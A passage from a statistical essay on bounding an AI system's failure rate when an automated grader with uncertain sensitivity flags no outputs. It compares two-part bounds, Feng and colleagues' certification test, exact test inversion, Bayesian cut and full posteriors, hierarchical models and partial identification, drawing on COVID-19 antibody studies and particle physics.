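The same squared term affects a rule that Lee and colleagues give for dividing a budget of human labels. The evaluator first labels a pilot set, for example ten sound outputs and ten failures, and then divides the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible. When the grader flags nothing, the rule assigns all the remaining labels to sound outputs. An evaluator who wants a low two-part bound should assign them to known failures instead, because only those raise s_L. With only ten failures in the validation set, eight of them caught by the grader, the equal-split bound would be 0.277%.

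This is consistent with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose tests involved far more flags. In their main simulation, the grader accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, with 1,000 test outputs and 200 validation cases. Even a model that never failed would therefore have received about 100 flags. They simulated 21 true accuracies from 0% to 100%, 10,000 times each. The interval's coverage stayed close to 95% throughout, while an interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few of the 21 values. They also estimated the win rates of six chatbots from human votes, and the intervals covered the true value in 95% to 99% of repeated random splits.

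They also show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate still works when the validation set and the test set have different shares of failures, provided the grader is as likely to flag a failure in one set as in the other, and the same holds for sound outputs. Several other corrections become biased when the shares differ, including prediction-powered inference, which adds the grader's average error on human-labelled cases to its raw score. This matters for rare failures because an evaluator usually has to collect known failures deliberately, so they make up far more of the validation set than of real outputs. The two-part bound also allows the shares to differ, since it uses the validation set only to bound sensitivity.

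### A threshold for certifying a failure rate

Feng and colleagues base their test on the flag rate that corresponds to r, the highest tolerable failure rate. The evaluator certifies the system if the share of flagged outputs is low enough to reject the hypothesis that the true failure rate is r or more. Feng and colleagues lower the threshold by 1.645 standard errors, where the standard error includes the uncertainty in the grader's estimated sensitivity and false-flag rate.

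Write t for the estimated sensitivity, and suppose validation produced no false flags. The threshold is then

tr − 1.645 × √( tr(1 − tr)/n + r² × t(1 − t)/m ).

With zero flags, the evaluator can certify any r that makes this positive. Squaring both sides and dropping a negligible term gives

r > 2.706 / (n × (t − 2.706 × (1 − t)/m)),

where 2.706 is the square of 1.645. In the running example the right-hand side is about 0.117%. This is below the 0.125% that would apply if the evaluator knew for certain that the sensitivity was 80%.

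The formula gives this low figure for two reasons. Its normal approximation uses 2.706 where the exact calculation uses 2.996, which by itself lowers the bound by nearly 10%. Its allowance for uncertain sensitivity then adds only 3.5%. The allowance is above zero because Feng and colleagues evaluate the uncertainty at the tolerated rate r instead of at an estimate of zero, but it remains small. With 4 of 5 known failures caught, the lowest certifiable rate is 0.130%, compared with a two-part bound of 0.433%.

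If the grader catches 20 of 20 known failures, then 1 − t is zero and the allowance disappears. The formula then gives an upper bound of 0.090%, which is lower than the bound for a grader known to be perfect. Yet a grader with 90% sensitivity catches all 20 about 12% of the time. Even if the grader is perfect, a system that fails at a rate of 0.0905% would get zero flags, and therefore a bound below its true rate, 6.6% of the time instead of 5%.

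According to the paper's abstract, the method controls false certification in finite samples. The theorem behind this claim limits the probability of false certification to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of each sample size, including the number of failures in the validation set. The theorem doesn't give the remainder's size, and 20 known failures are too few to assume that it is negligible. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may lose precision when failures are rare or when the validation set has fewer than about five cases, and suggest using Clopper-Pearson limits instead. They also require a separate dataset for choosing the grader, because an evaluator who picks the best of several graders on the validation set will overestimate that grader's sensitivity.

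Their method also requires the human-labelled set to be a random sample of the system's outputs, which is impractical when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a random sample of 100 outputs will contain no failures about 90% of the time, and the evaluator will have nothing from which to estimate sensitivity.

The method works well for common failures. The main simulation used a tolerated failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels. The false certification rate stayed around the intended 5% in this simulation and on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers. When the grader was good enough, the test certified safe models more often than a test using only the human labels. Prediction-powered inference usually did even better, but no practical method matched an ideal test with known sensitivity and specificity. Feng and colleagues call this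 shortfall the "oracle gap" and attribute it to having to estimate the grader's error rates.

In one case in their appendix, the test wrongly certified a classifier of offensive posts whose true error rate was 41%, above the tolerated 30%. In a validation set of 25 posts, the grader caught all 8 of the classifier's errors but also flagged 9 of its 17 correct labels. This false-flag rate of 53% was a large overestimate, since the grader flagged only 45% of the full dataset. As a result, the test attributed too many flags to false alarms. The two-part bound can't fail in this way because it never subtracts false flags.

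### Exact test inversion

Normal approximations also caused trouble during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers estimated how many people had antibodies while infections were still uncommon. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity and Sensitivity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) replaced the approximation with simulation. The survey that motivated the paper, in Santa Clara County, California, found 50 positives among 3,330 people. The estimate of the test's sensitivity came from 157 samples known to contain antibodies, of which 130 tested positive. The estimate of its specificity came at first from 371 samples known to lack them, of which 368 tested negative.

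The method checks each possible prevalence in turn and keeps those that the data don't reject:

1. It computes 99.9% confidence intervals for the share of positives, the sensitivity and the specificity.
2. For a candidate prevalence, it lists a fine grid of combinations of the three that lie within those intervals and imply that prevalence.
3. For each combination, it simulates many studies of the same size, and in each one divides the distance between the estimated and the candidate prevalence by the estimated standard error.
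4. The p-value for a combination is the share of simulated studies in which this ratio is at least as extreme as in the real study, and the p-value for the prevalence is the largest over all its combinations.
5. The confidence interval contains every prevalence with a p-value of at least 0.047. The missing 0.003 allows for errors in the three intervals of the first step.

Statisticians call this inverting a test. For Santa Clara, this exact method gave an interval from 0% to 2.06%, slightly wider than the 0% to 1.93% from a bootstrap, which resamples from the estimated rates. In simulations with a true prevalence of 1.2%, a specificity of 99.6% and the original validation sets, the interval contained the true prevalence 98.2% of the time with the exact method, 89.8% with the bootstrap and 88.6% with a normal approximation. The exact method's coverage guarantee does not account for simulation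 error, and in one setting with perfect specificity and a larger validation set, its coverage was 93.2%.

When the grader flags nothing and validation also showed no false flags, the estimated standard error is zero and the ratio in the third step is infinite. Only simulated studies that also produce zero flags are as extreme, so the p-value is the probability of zero flags. The known failures then affect the bound only through the 99.9% interval for sensitivity. If the grader caught 16 of 20 known failures, the exact interval starts at 41.4%, and the upper bound on the failure rate is (1 − 0.047^(1/3000)) / 0.414 = 0.246%.

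The method becomes a two-part bound with a very uneven split, 4.7% for q and 0.05% for s. That split is too extreme for 20 known failures, so the result is worse than the ordinary two-part bound of 0.218%. With five known failures it is much worse, and with 100 it is somewhat better. Cai and colleagues also offer a faster version that fixes sensitivity at its estimate. It did well in most of their simulations, where uncertainty about specificity mattered more, but here it would give 0.127%, almost the same bound as if sensitivity were known to be 80%.

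The weakness comes from how the method ranks results, and test inversion works with other rankings. One option is to rank each possible result by its equal-split two-part bound, with lower bounds counting as more extreme. In the running example, the only results at least as extreme as the observed one are those with zero flags and 16 or more catches. Their probability is (1 − ps)^3000 multiplied by the probability of catching at least 16 of 20. As sensitivity rises, zero flags become less likely and 16 or more catches become more likely. At a failure rate of 0.110%, the product peaks at 5% when s is about 87%. At any higher failure rate, such a result would have a probability below 5% whatever the sensitivity, so the upper bound is 0.110%.

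| Known failures caught | Two-part bound, equal split | Method of Cai and colleagues | Inversion ranked by the two-part bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.433% | 0.997% | 0.158% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.218% | 0.246% | 0.110% |
| 80 of 100 | 0.174% | 0.158% | 0.115% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.148% | 0.149% | 0.100% |

The figures in the last column have the full 95% guarantee, and this ranking can never give a higher bound than the two-part method. Exact inversion can therefore give a much lower bound than the two-part method, but some of its results are strange. Catching 80 of 100 known failures gives a higher bound than catching 16 of 20, although it is better evidence of the same catch rate. Catching 20 of 20 gives the same bound as a perfect grader, although it doesn't prove that the grader is perfect.

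The guarantee covers the whole study, including the validation. Its error rate is an average over all the validation results the evaluator might have obtained, so the bound can be wrong more often after some results if it is wrong less often after others. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% and the grader catches 16 of 20 known failures. A system with a failure rate just above 0.110% will then get zero flags 7.1% of the time, and each time the bound will be too low.

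This matters if the evaluator validates a grader once and then uses it to test many systems, because chance error from the same 20 cases affects every test. The two-part bound is more reliable under such reuse. With the 4%/1% split, at least 99% of validation sets give an s_L no higher than the true sensitivity, and after any of those, each later test has at most a 4% chance of giving a bound that is too low. For a grader in regular use, 0.206% is therefore safer to report than 0.110%.

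## Averaging over a prior distribution for sensitivity

A Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to each possible sensitivity and averages over the sensitivities. The evaluator needs a prior distribution for the grader's sensitivity s and another for the true failure rate p. Given these priors and the data, the true failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the resulting credible bound.

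The usual prior for s is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density between 0 and 1 is proportional to s^(a−1) × (1 − s)^(b−1). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, under which all sensitivities are equally plausible. If the grader catches k of m known failures, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by a factor proportional to s^k × (1 − s)^(m−k), so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + m − k).

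In the running example, the grader caught 16 of 20 known failures, so a uniform prior becomes Beta(17, 5). Its mean is 17/22, or 77.3%, slightly below the observed 80% because the uniform prior has the same effect on the mean as one extra catch and one extra miss. 95% of the probability lies between 58.1% and 91.8%, and only 0.36% lies below 50%.

### The averaged probability of zero flags

If the sensitivity is s, the probability of zero flags in n outputs is (1 − ps)^n. To average this over the beta distribution, expand the power into terms of the form C(n, j) × (−p)^j × s^j and replace each s^j by its mean, which is

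a(a + 1)…(a + j − 1) / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + j − 1)].

The sum of these terms is a standard function, the hypergeometric function:

averaged probability of zero flags = ₂F₁(−n, a; a + b; p).

When p is small, (1 − ps)^n is almost exactly e^(−nps), and the average simplifies to ₁F₁(a; a + b; −np), which depends on n and p only through their product. For Beta(17, 5), the average falls to 5% when np is about 3.96, so the averaged bound for 3,000 outputs is 0.132%.

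Physicists have used this kind of average since 1992, when Cousins and Highland discussed in *Incorporating systematic uncertainties into an upper limit* how an uncertain experimental sensitivity affects an upper limit. *Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics* calls their approach "semi"-Bayesian. Their method averages over the detector's efficiency, which corresponds to s, but treats the rate of the process as a fixed unknown, so it needs no prior for p.

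### Why averaging adds so little

The averaged bound is only 6% higher than the 0.125% bound for a sensitivity known to be 80%. More than half of that difference comes from the prior's lower mean sensitivity of 77.3%. With sensitivity fixed at that mean, the bound would be 0.129%, so the averaging itself adds only about 2%.

At a failure rate of 0.132%, zero flags have a probability of 10% if the sensitivity is 58.1%, and 2.6% if it is 91.8%. A grader that is worse than expected makes a clean result more likely and a better one makes it less likely, and the two effects nearly cancel. They don't cancel completely, because the probability of zero flags rises faster as s falls than it drops as s rises. If m is now the mean of the distribution for s, and r is its standard deviation divided by its mean, the bound is roughly

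(3 / (nm)) × (1 + 1.5r²).

Here r is 11.3%, so the correction is 1.9%. An r of 5% would add 0.4%, because the correction grows with the square of r. Smith (2008), in *Multiplicative scale uncertainties in the unified approach for constructing confidence intervals*, found the same quadratic growth in physics experiments with many events, for relative uncertainties of up to 30%.

The shortcut fails when sensitivity is very uncertain. For a uniform distribution, r is 58% and the formula gives 0.30%, while the exact average gives 0.67%. The cancellation requires low sensitivities to be improbable, as they are after 16 catches in 20. If the distribution put more weight near zero, the bound could be much higher. With 16 catches in 20, the averaged bound is well below the two-part bound of 0.218%, which uses a lower limit on sensitivity instead of an average.

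### Two versions of the posterior

To say how probable it is that p is below some value, the evaluator must also give p a prior. With a uniform prior on p, the joint posterior density of p and s is proportional to

(1 − ps)^n × s^16 × (1 − s)^4.

In this posterior, the zero flags also change the distribution of s. Integrating the first factor over all values of p gives [1 − (1 − s)^(n+1)] / ((n + 1)s), which is nearly 1/((n + 1)s) unless s is tiny. The density of s is therefore multiplied by 1/s, which lowers the exponent of s by one. This turns Beta(17, 5) into Beta(16, 5) and reduces the mean sensitivity from 77.3% to 76.2%. For a given s, the probability that p exceeds x is about (1 − xs)^(n+1). Averaged over Beta(16, 5), this probability equals 5% when x is 0.134%, which is the upper bound on p.

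Zero flags lower the estimate of s because a poor grader is one explanation for a clean result. An evaluator may prefer to let only the validation set determine s. Statisticians call this cutting feedback, and the result is a cut posterior. In general, the first module of an analysis (here, validating the grader) supplies results to a second (here, testing the system). The cut posterior for s is the one from the first module, as *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (2025) explains. The evaluator then derives the distribution of p for each s in the usual way, so uncertainty about sensitivity still carries over to the failure rate. *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (2021) writes the cut posterior as the full posterior divided by a feedback term, which is 1/((n + 1)s) in the running example.

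With the cut, s keeps its Beta(17, 5) distribution and the bound is 0.132%. This is the averaged bound with an exponent of n + 1 instead of n, which makes no visible difference.

| Known failures caught | Distribution of s from validation | Bound from the cut posterior | Bound from the full posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | Beta(1, 1) | 0.67% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | Beta(5, 2) | 0.154% | 0.173% |
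| 16 of 20 | Beta(17, 5) | 0.132% | 0.134% |
| 80 of 100 | Beta(81, 21) | 0.126% | 0.126% |
| 20 of 20 | Beta(21, 1) | 0.105% | 0.105% |

Both versions use uniform priors throughout the table. Their bounds agree closely once the grader has caught a fair number of known failures, because lowering a by one then changes little.

Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, made a similar correction in particle physics. They calculated upper limits for the rate of a process when a detector records few or no events and a separate measurement gives its efficiency. With no events, their 90% limit is 2.3026 if the efficiency is exactly 1, and 2.3531 if it is 1.0 ± 0.1. Their efficiency has a gamma distribution, and a flat prior on the rate lowers its shape parameter by one, just as it lowers a in the beta distribution.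 Without this reduction, the limit would be 2.3293, so averaging accounts for about half of the 2.2% increase and the reduction accounts for the rest.

### With no validation data

The top row of the table shows how far apart the two versions can be. If the evaluator has never validated the grader and gives both p and s uniform priors, the joint posterior density is proportional to (1 − ps)^n alone. Integrating over s leaves a density for p proportional to

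[1 − (1 − p)^(n+1)] / p.

The integral of this expression from 0 to 1 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1), which is 8.584 for 3,000 outputs. For any p well above 1/n, the expression is practically 1/p, so the integral from x to 1 is −ln x. The bound is the x for which this is 5% of the total:

−ln x = 0.05 × 8.584 = 0.429, which gives x = 65%.

The cut posterior keeps s uniform, so the probability that p exceeds x is the average of (1 − xs)^(n+1) over s from 0 to 1, which is about 1/((n + 2)x). Setting this to 5% gives x = 20/3,002, or 0.67%.

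The full posterior gives such a high bound because the uniform prior puts a 50% probability on failure rates above one in two. If the system failed that often, zero flags in 3,000 outputs would be almost impossible unless the grader missed nearly every failure, so the posterior shifts towards very low sensitivities. The probability that s is below 1.4% rises from 1.4% under the prior to 50% under the posterior. Heinrich and colleagues' limit is infinite under a flat prior in the corresponding physics case, where the efficiency measurement records no events. The bound here is finite only because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

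A more realistic prior on p removes most of the disagreement. Suppose the evaluator uses Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of one failure in 1,000 outputs, and still knows nothing about the grader. The full posterior gives a bound of 0.18% and the cut posterior 0.15%. But the prior alone puts 95% of its probability below 0.30%, so much of the apparent precision comes from the prior rather than the test.

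### Which version to use

The full posterior follows from the ordinary rules of probability, and *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) notes that it gives reliable inferences when the model is correctly specified. It allows a surprising test result to lower the estimate of the grader's sensitivity. Suppose people read the outputs of an earlier version of the system and found that 1% were failures, and the new version has only minor changes. If the new version still fails at that rate, a grader with 80% sensitivity should flag about 24 of 3,000 outputs, and the chance that it flags none is less than one in ten billion. The evaluator should wonder whether the grader works on these outputs at all. The full posterior accounts for this possibility if the prior on p reflects the earlier finding. The cut posterior leaves the estimated sensitivity at about 77%, so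 the clean result only lowers the estimate of the system's failure rate.

The case for the cut is that most priors on p don't contain such information. The probability of zero flags depends on p and s only through their product, so seeing zero flags can change the estimate of s only through the prior on p. If the evaluator chose a uniform prior for convenience, the change in s reflects that choice, not the grader's performance. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) lists several reasons for cutting feedback, including lack of identifiability, the danger that a misspecified module corrupts a sound one, and the possibility that people develop modules separately. With the cut, several teams that use the same grader can all start from Beta(17, 5), and no team's test results change it.

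A disadvantage of the cut is that the result is no longer an ordinary posterior. According to *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*, the cut and full posteriors may concentrate on different values of the parameters. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) proposes a compromise that weakens the influence of a module without removing it.

Epidemiologists often use something close to the cut version. In probabilistic bias analysis, they draw a test's error rates from a prior distribution and use them to correct the observed counts, but don't update the prior on those counts. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* uses this method and notes that it gives nearly the same results as a full Bayesian analysis when the data contain little information about the error rates. The two approaches already differ by 12% in the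 4-of-5 row of the table, and by a factor of almost 100 without validation.

When the priors on p and s are independent, zero flags can only shift the distribution of s downwards, so the upper bound on p from the full posterior is never below the one from the cut posterior. A cautious evaluator can report the full-posterior bound, which is only slightly higher after 20 validation cases. If the two bounds differ substantially, the evaluator should collect more known failures or find a better-supported prior on p before quoting either one.

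### The prior on the failure rate

The effect of the prior on p is easiest to see with a perfect grader. In that case, a Beta(a, b) prior on p and no failures in n outputs give a Beta(a, b + n) posterior. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound is very close to 3/(n + 1), which is almost the same as the rule of three's 3/n. For 3,000 outputs, both give 0.1%.

Other priors that could be considered neutral give different bounds. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 1 and lowers the bound to 0.064%. Winkler and colleagues found that with a Beta(a, a) prior, the bound in their contrast-agent example falls from 1.8% when a is 1 toward zero as a approaches zero. In most problems the data soon outweigh the choice among such priors, but with no events the posterior's first parameter remains a, however large the sample.

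With the running example's grader and the full posterior, the Jeffreys prior gives a bound of 0.085%. The feedback is weaker than with a uniform prior because it lowers the first parameter of the distribution for s only from 17 to 16.5. The bound is below the 0.0998% that a perfect grader would support as a confidence bound, so it can't have the same guarantee. Even with a perfect grader, the Jeffreys bound is 0.064%, and a system with a 0.07% failure rate would get zero flags 12% of the time. The bound would be too low each time. Heinrich and colleagues observed a similar shortfall in one of their examples, where the corresponding prior lowered the minimum coverage of a 90% limit to about 87%, while limits with a flat prior covered the true rate more often than necessary.

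Heinrich and colleagues also prove that Bayesian limits have the stated coverage on average if the true values vary from study to study according to the prior. A 95% credible bound is then correct in 95% of studies overall, though not necessarily in 95% of studies at each failure rate. They consider this result academic for a flat prior, because the average gives most weight to high rates while researchers usually care about low ones.

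Winkler and colleagues prefer informative priors. A uniform prior gives a contrast agent an even chance of harming more than half of patients, which they argue no reasonable person would believe. They instead assume that the new agent's risk averages 0.15%, the known risk of the old agent, and has a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both assumptions. After 167 patients without a reaction, it gives an upper bound of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

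The distribution fitted to those two modest-sounding assumptions gives an even chance that the new agent harms fewer than about one patient in 700 million. Few radiologists would have agreed to that, and it is a large part of why the bound is so low. An evaluator who fits a beta distribution to a mean and an upper percentile should also check its median before using it.

A Beta(1, 999) prior is easier to justify, because it corresponds to a uniform prior updated with about 1,000 outputs that careful human readers found free of failures. Combined with the running example's data, it gives a bound of about 0.09% with either version of the posterior. Each of these earlier outputs counts in full, while each output in the new test counts as only about three-quarters of an output, because the grader would miss some failures. If the evaluator hasn't read any such outputs, the smaller upper bound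 rests on an assumption, and a reader who rejects the assumption has no reason to accept the bound.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as a best estimate. A newborn screening programme had returned about 13,000 correct negatives when one co-author's daughter became the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate put her probability of having the disorder below 2%. This seemingly cautious choice understated the danger to the child. Using the posterior mean from a Beta(1, 999) prior on the false-positive rate instead put the probability at 5.3%.

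The same distinction applies to an evaluator who wants to know how many failures to expect in use. In the running example, with uniform priors and the full posterior, the mean failure rate is 0.044%, a third of the bound, so the evaluator should expect about 44 failures in the next 100,000 outputs. Multiplying the bound by 100,000 gives 134, and there is only a 5% chance that the true failure rate is high enough to produce more than that on average.

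### When the failure rate and sensitivity are related

All these calculations assume that the priors on p and s are independent, so that learning one would not change the evaluator's beliefs about the other. Heinrich and colleagues make the corresponding assumption when they multiply separate priors for the rate and the efficiency. A detector's efficiency is usually unrelated to how often a particle decays, but an AI grader may share the weaknesses of the system it grades, especially if both come from the same underlying model.

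Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether a set of tasks is easy or hard for current models, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. On easy tasks the system fails at a rate of 0.02% and the grader catches 90% of failures. On hard tasks the system fails at a rate of 0.2% and the grader catches 30% of failures. The probability that the grader flags none of 3,000 outputs is 58% if the tasks are easy and 17% if they are hard. A test with no flags therefore lowers the probability that the failure rate is 0.2% from 50% to 22%.

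An evaluator who assumes that failure rate and sensitivity are independent would also give each failure rate and each sensitivity a probability of one half, but would treat all four combinations as equally likely. After the same test, this evaluator would put the probability of the higher failure rate at only 11%. Half of the prior probability for the higher rate would go to a combination that can't occur, in which the system fails often and the grader catches 90% of its failures. The clean test would then almost rule out that combination.

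Assuming independence can also overstate the probability of the higher failure rate. If the developer has trained the system to avoid outputs that this grader flags, a low failure rate may go together with a low sensitivity, because the remaining failures are the ones the grader misses. With the same numbers paired in this way, the probability of the higher rate after a clean test is only 0.5%. Zero flags don't show which kind of dependence is more likely, so the evaluator needs to judge that from how the system and the grader were built.

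### Sensitivity that varies between studies

Using Beta(17, 5) assumes that the grader's sensitivity is the same in validation and in the test. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) dropped that assumption, using the Santa Clara County antibody survey that also motivated the exact method of Cai and colleagues.

They began with a model that pools the validation data from the survey's first report, in which the test was positive in 103 of 122 samples with antibodies and negative in 399 of 401 without them. With uniform priors on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, the 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0% to 1.8%. The interval extended down to 0% mainly because specificity was uncertain enough that false positives could have accounted for most or all of the survey's 50 positives.

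The survey's second report listed three studies of sensitivity and 13 of specificity. Carpenter and Gelman (2020) tabulate the sensitivity studies in *Seroprevalence and test characteristic meta-analysis*. In those studies, the test detected 78 of 85, 27 of 37 and 25 of 35 known positives, giving observed sensitivities of 92%, 73% and 71%. Gelman and Carpenter argue that researchers shouldn't simply pool such results, because sensitivity can vary from one experiment to another.

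They used a hierarchical model instead, in which each study has its own sensitivity, s. The log odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The sensitivity studies provide estimates of μ and σ, and the sensitivity in the Santa Clara survey is another draw from the same distribution. Specificity has a parallel model. If σ is zero, all the studies share one sensitivity and the model reduces to pooling, whereas a large σ means the earlier studies provide little information about sensitivity in the Santa Clara survey.

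Three studies are too few to determine σ. Gelman and Carpenter first gave σ a weak prior, the positive half of a normal distribution with a scale of 1. For a typical sensitivity of 80%, a σ of 1 means that about two-thirds of studies have sensitivities between 60% and 92%. They then repeated the analysis with a scale of 0.3 for both sensitivity and specificity.

| Prior scale for variation between studies | 95% interval for sensitivity in the survey | Median prevalence | 95% interval for prevalence |
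|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak) | 6.5% to 100% | 1.6% | 0% to 16% |
| 0.3 (stronger) | 62% to 96% | 1.6% | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The upper end of the interval for prevalence fell from 16% to 2.1%, although the data and the median stayed the same. Only 1.5% of the people in the survey tested positive, so a prevalence of 16% would require a sensitivity below 10%. None of the three studies found a sensitivity anywhere near that low, but the weak prior allowed σ to be very large, so the sensitivity in a new study could be almost anything.

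Gelman (2020), in *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study*, had found the same pattern a few weeks earlier. The upper end was 16.8% under the weak prior and 2.4% when he reduced the scale for sensitivity to 0.2. In further analyses, Gelman and Carpenter found that a scale of 0.5 or less was needed to rule out extremely high prevalences. The prior for specificity could be weaker because 13 studies provided information about it.

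They chose the stronger prior after seeing the results of the weak one, which would be a serious fault in a confidence procedure. They defend the choice by saying the implausible result reminded them that, as they already knew, sensitivity shouldn't vary so much between laboratories. They also point out that the survey's own analysis had effectively set σ to zero by pooling, a much stronger assumption that nobody had stated as a prior. Both points are fair, but the upper end of 2.1% still depends on their judgement of how much laboratories differ.

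In *Building up to a hierarchical model*, Gelman and Vehtari (2022) checked this dependence with a diagnostic that changes the weights of the prior and the data in turn and measures how far the posterior moves. In the weak-prior model, the prevalence estimate responded about ten times as strongly to the priors on average sensitivity and specificity as to the survey's count of positives.

An evaluator who has validated a grader on one collection of 20 failures has even less information about σ than the three antibody studies provided. One collection can't show how much sensitivity varies from system to system, so a hierarchical model would return the prior on σ. Adding 80 failures from the same source would make the sensitivity estimate for that source more precise but would leave σ just as uncertain. To estimate σ, the evaluator would need known failures from several systems and a separate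 count of how many the grader caught from each.

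## Assuming only that sensitivity lies in a range

Instead of choosing a prior distribution for sensitivity, an evaluator can assume only that it lies between two limits, s_L and s_U. For example, the evaluator might assume that the grader catches between 50% and 90% of this system's failures. The range bound is the resulting upper bound on the failure rate.

### Partial identification

Economists call this approach partial identification. The analyst chooses assumptions weak enough to be credible and reports every value of the unknown quantity that is compatible with them and with the data. Molinari (2020) calls the set of these values the sharp identification region in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a survey of the field. A larger set that contains the sharp region, called an outer region, is still correct but less informative. Molinari separates identification from sampling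 error by first assuming that the analyst knows the distribution of the observable data exactly.

For a grader, this means supposing that the evaluator knows the detected rate q. If there are no false flags, q = ps, so p = q/s. The failure rate is lowest when sensitivity is at the top of its range and highest when it is at the bottom:

q/s_U ≤ p ≤ q/s_L,

with the upper end cut off at 1 if necessary. These bounds are sharp. For any p between them, a sensitivity of q/p lies in the assumed range and produces exactly the observed q, so the data can't exclude that p. Any p outside them would need a sensitivity outside the range. If the grader flags 1% of outputs and its sensitivity is between 50% and 90%, the failure rate is between 1.11% and 2%. Stoye (2021), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, derives the same interval for the share of infected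 people among those who take a medical test.

Specificity can have a range too, from c_L to c_U. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives the failure rate as (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1), which falls as s rises and rises with c, provided the grader flags failures more often than sound outputs. The bounds become

(q + c_L − 1)/(s_U + c_L − 1) ≤ p ≤ (q + c_U − 1)/(s_L + c_U − 1),

with zero in place of a negative lower end. If the specificity in the example is between 99.5% and 100%, the failure rate is between 0.56% and 2%. The upper end hasn't moved, because the range still allows a grader that never raises false flags. If specificity could be as low as 99%, false flags could account for all the flags and the lower end would be zero.

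### What happens at zero

If the detected rate q is exactly zero and s_L is positive, both ends of the interval are zero, because even a grader that catches one failure in a million would eventually flag something if the system had a positive failure rate. If s_L is zero, the grader might catch nothing, so the failure rate could be anything from 0 to 1. When q is zero, the sharp region therefore depends only on whether s_L is above zero.

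No finite test can show that q is exactly zero. After zero flags in n outputs, the range bound is the formula for a known sensitivity, with s_L in place of s:

p ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s_L, or about 3/(n s_L).

In the running example, the bound is 0.20% if s_L is 0.5 and 0.50% if s_L is 0.2. The upper limit s_U does not affect the bound, so changing the assumed range from 50–90% to 50–100% makes no difference. A very small s_L no longer gives a useful bound, though it did when q was known exactly. With 3,000 outputs, an s_L of 0.1% gives an upper bound of 99.8%, and anything lower gives no bound at all.

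Sampling error is a minor concern in most studies that use partial identification. Stoye estimated infection rates from so many tests that the standard errors were at least a hundred times smaller than the estimates, but his intervals were often tens of percentage points wide. When a grader flags nothing, all of the interval's width comes from sampling error, which a low s_L magnifies.

### Coverage across the range

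The range bound has at least 95% coverage at every sensitivity in the assumed range. Suppose s_L is 0.5 and the true failure rate is just above the resulting bound of 0.20%. The system then gets zero flags, making the bound too low, 5% of the time if the true sensitivity is 50% and only 0.8% of the time if it is 80%. Coverage is exactly 95% only when sensitivity is at the lower end of the range and the grader raises no false flags. If the true sensitivity is below the range, the 95% guarantee no longer holds. The same system would get zero flags 9% of the time at 40% sensitivity and 30% of the time at 20%.

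Sensitivity can differ between kinds of failure and between systems. The range bound holds without an estimate of this variation, as long as the average sensitivity over each system's failures is at least s_L. Stoye makes a similar point about COVID-19 swabs, which may be less sensitive when more of the people tested have no symptoms.

For a two-sided interval, "95% coverage" can mean a 95% probability of containing the whole set of compatible values or a 95% probability of containing the true value. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proved that an interval always covers the true value at least as often as it covers the whole set, because the true value is in the set. An analyst who only needs to cover the true value can therefore report a shorter interval.

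Suppose the grader had flagged 30 of the 3,000 outputs with no false flags, and its sensitivity is between 50% and 90%. The estimated set for the failure rate runs from 1.11% to 2%. To cover the whole set, the evaluator takes the estimate of q plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, then divides the lower limit by 0.9 and the upper limit by 0.5, which gives 0.72% to 2.71%. To cover only the true rate, the evaluator can use 1.645 standard errors, which gives 0.78% to 2.60%. This is enough because the true rate can't be near both ends of a wide set. If it is near the upper end, the interval's lower limit will almost never be above it, so the evaluator can allot the whole 5% error to the upper limit. The same reasoning applies at the lower end.

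This argument fails when the set is narrow. If s_L and s_U are almost equal, the interval can miss the true value on either side, and 1.645 standard errors give only about 90% coverage. The interval would also be shorter than the usual one for a sensitivity known exactly, even though less is known about the grader. Imbens and Manski fix this with a multiplier between 1.645 and 1.96 that depends on the set's width relative to the sampling error. According to *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020), most later work has also aimed to cover the true value wherever it lies in the set.

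The choice of definition doesn't matter for an upper bound alone. To cover the whole set, the bound only has to cover the set's upper end, and it must cover that end anyway because the true rate may be there. In the running example, an s_L of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.20% under either definition.

### Infection rates early in the pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had tested few people, mostly those with symptoms, and the tests missed some infections. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used partial identification to bound the share of the population that had been infected. They assumed that every positive test was correct and that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people. They also assumed that the test's negative predictive value, the share of people with negative results who were uninfected,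 was between 60% and 90%.

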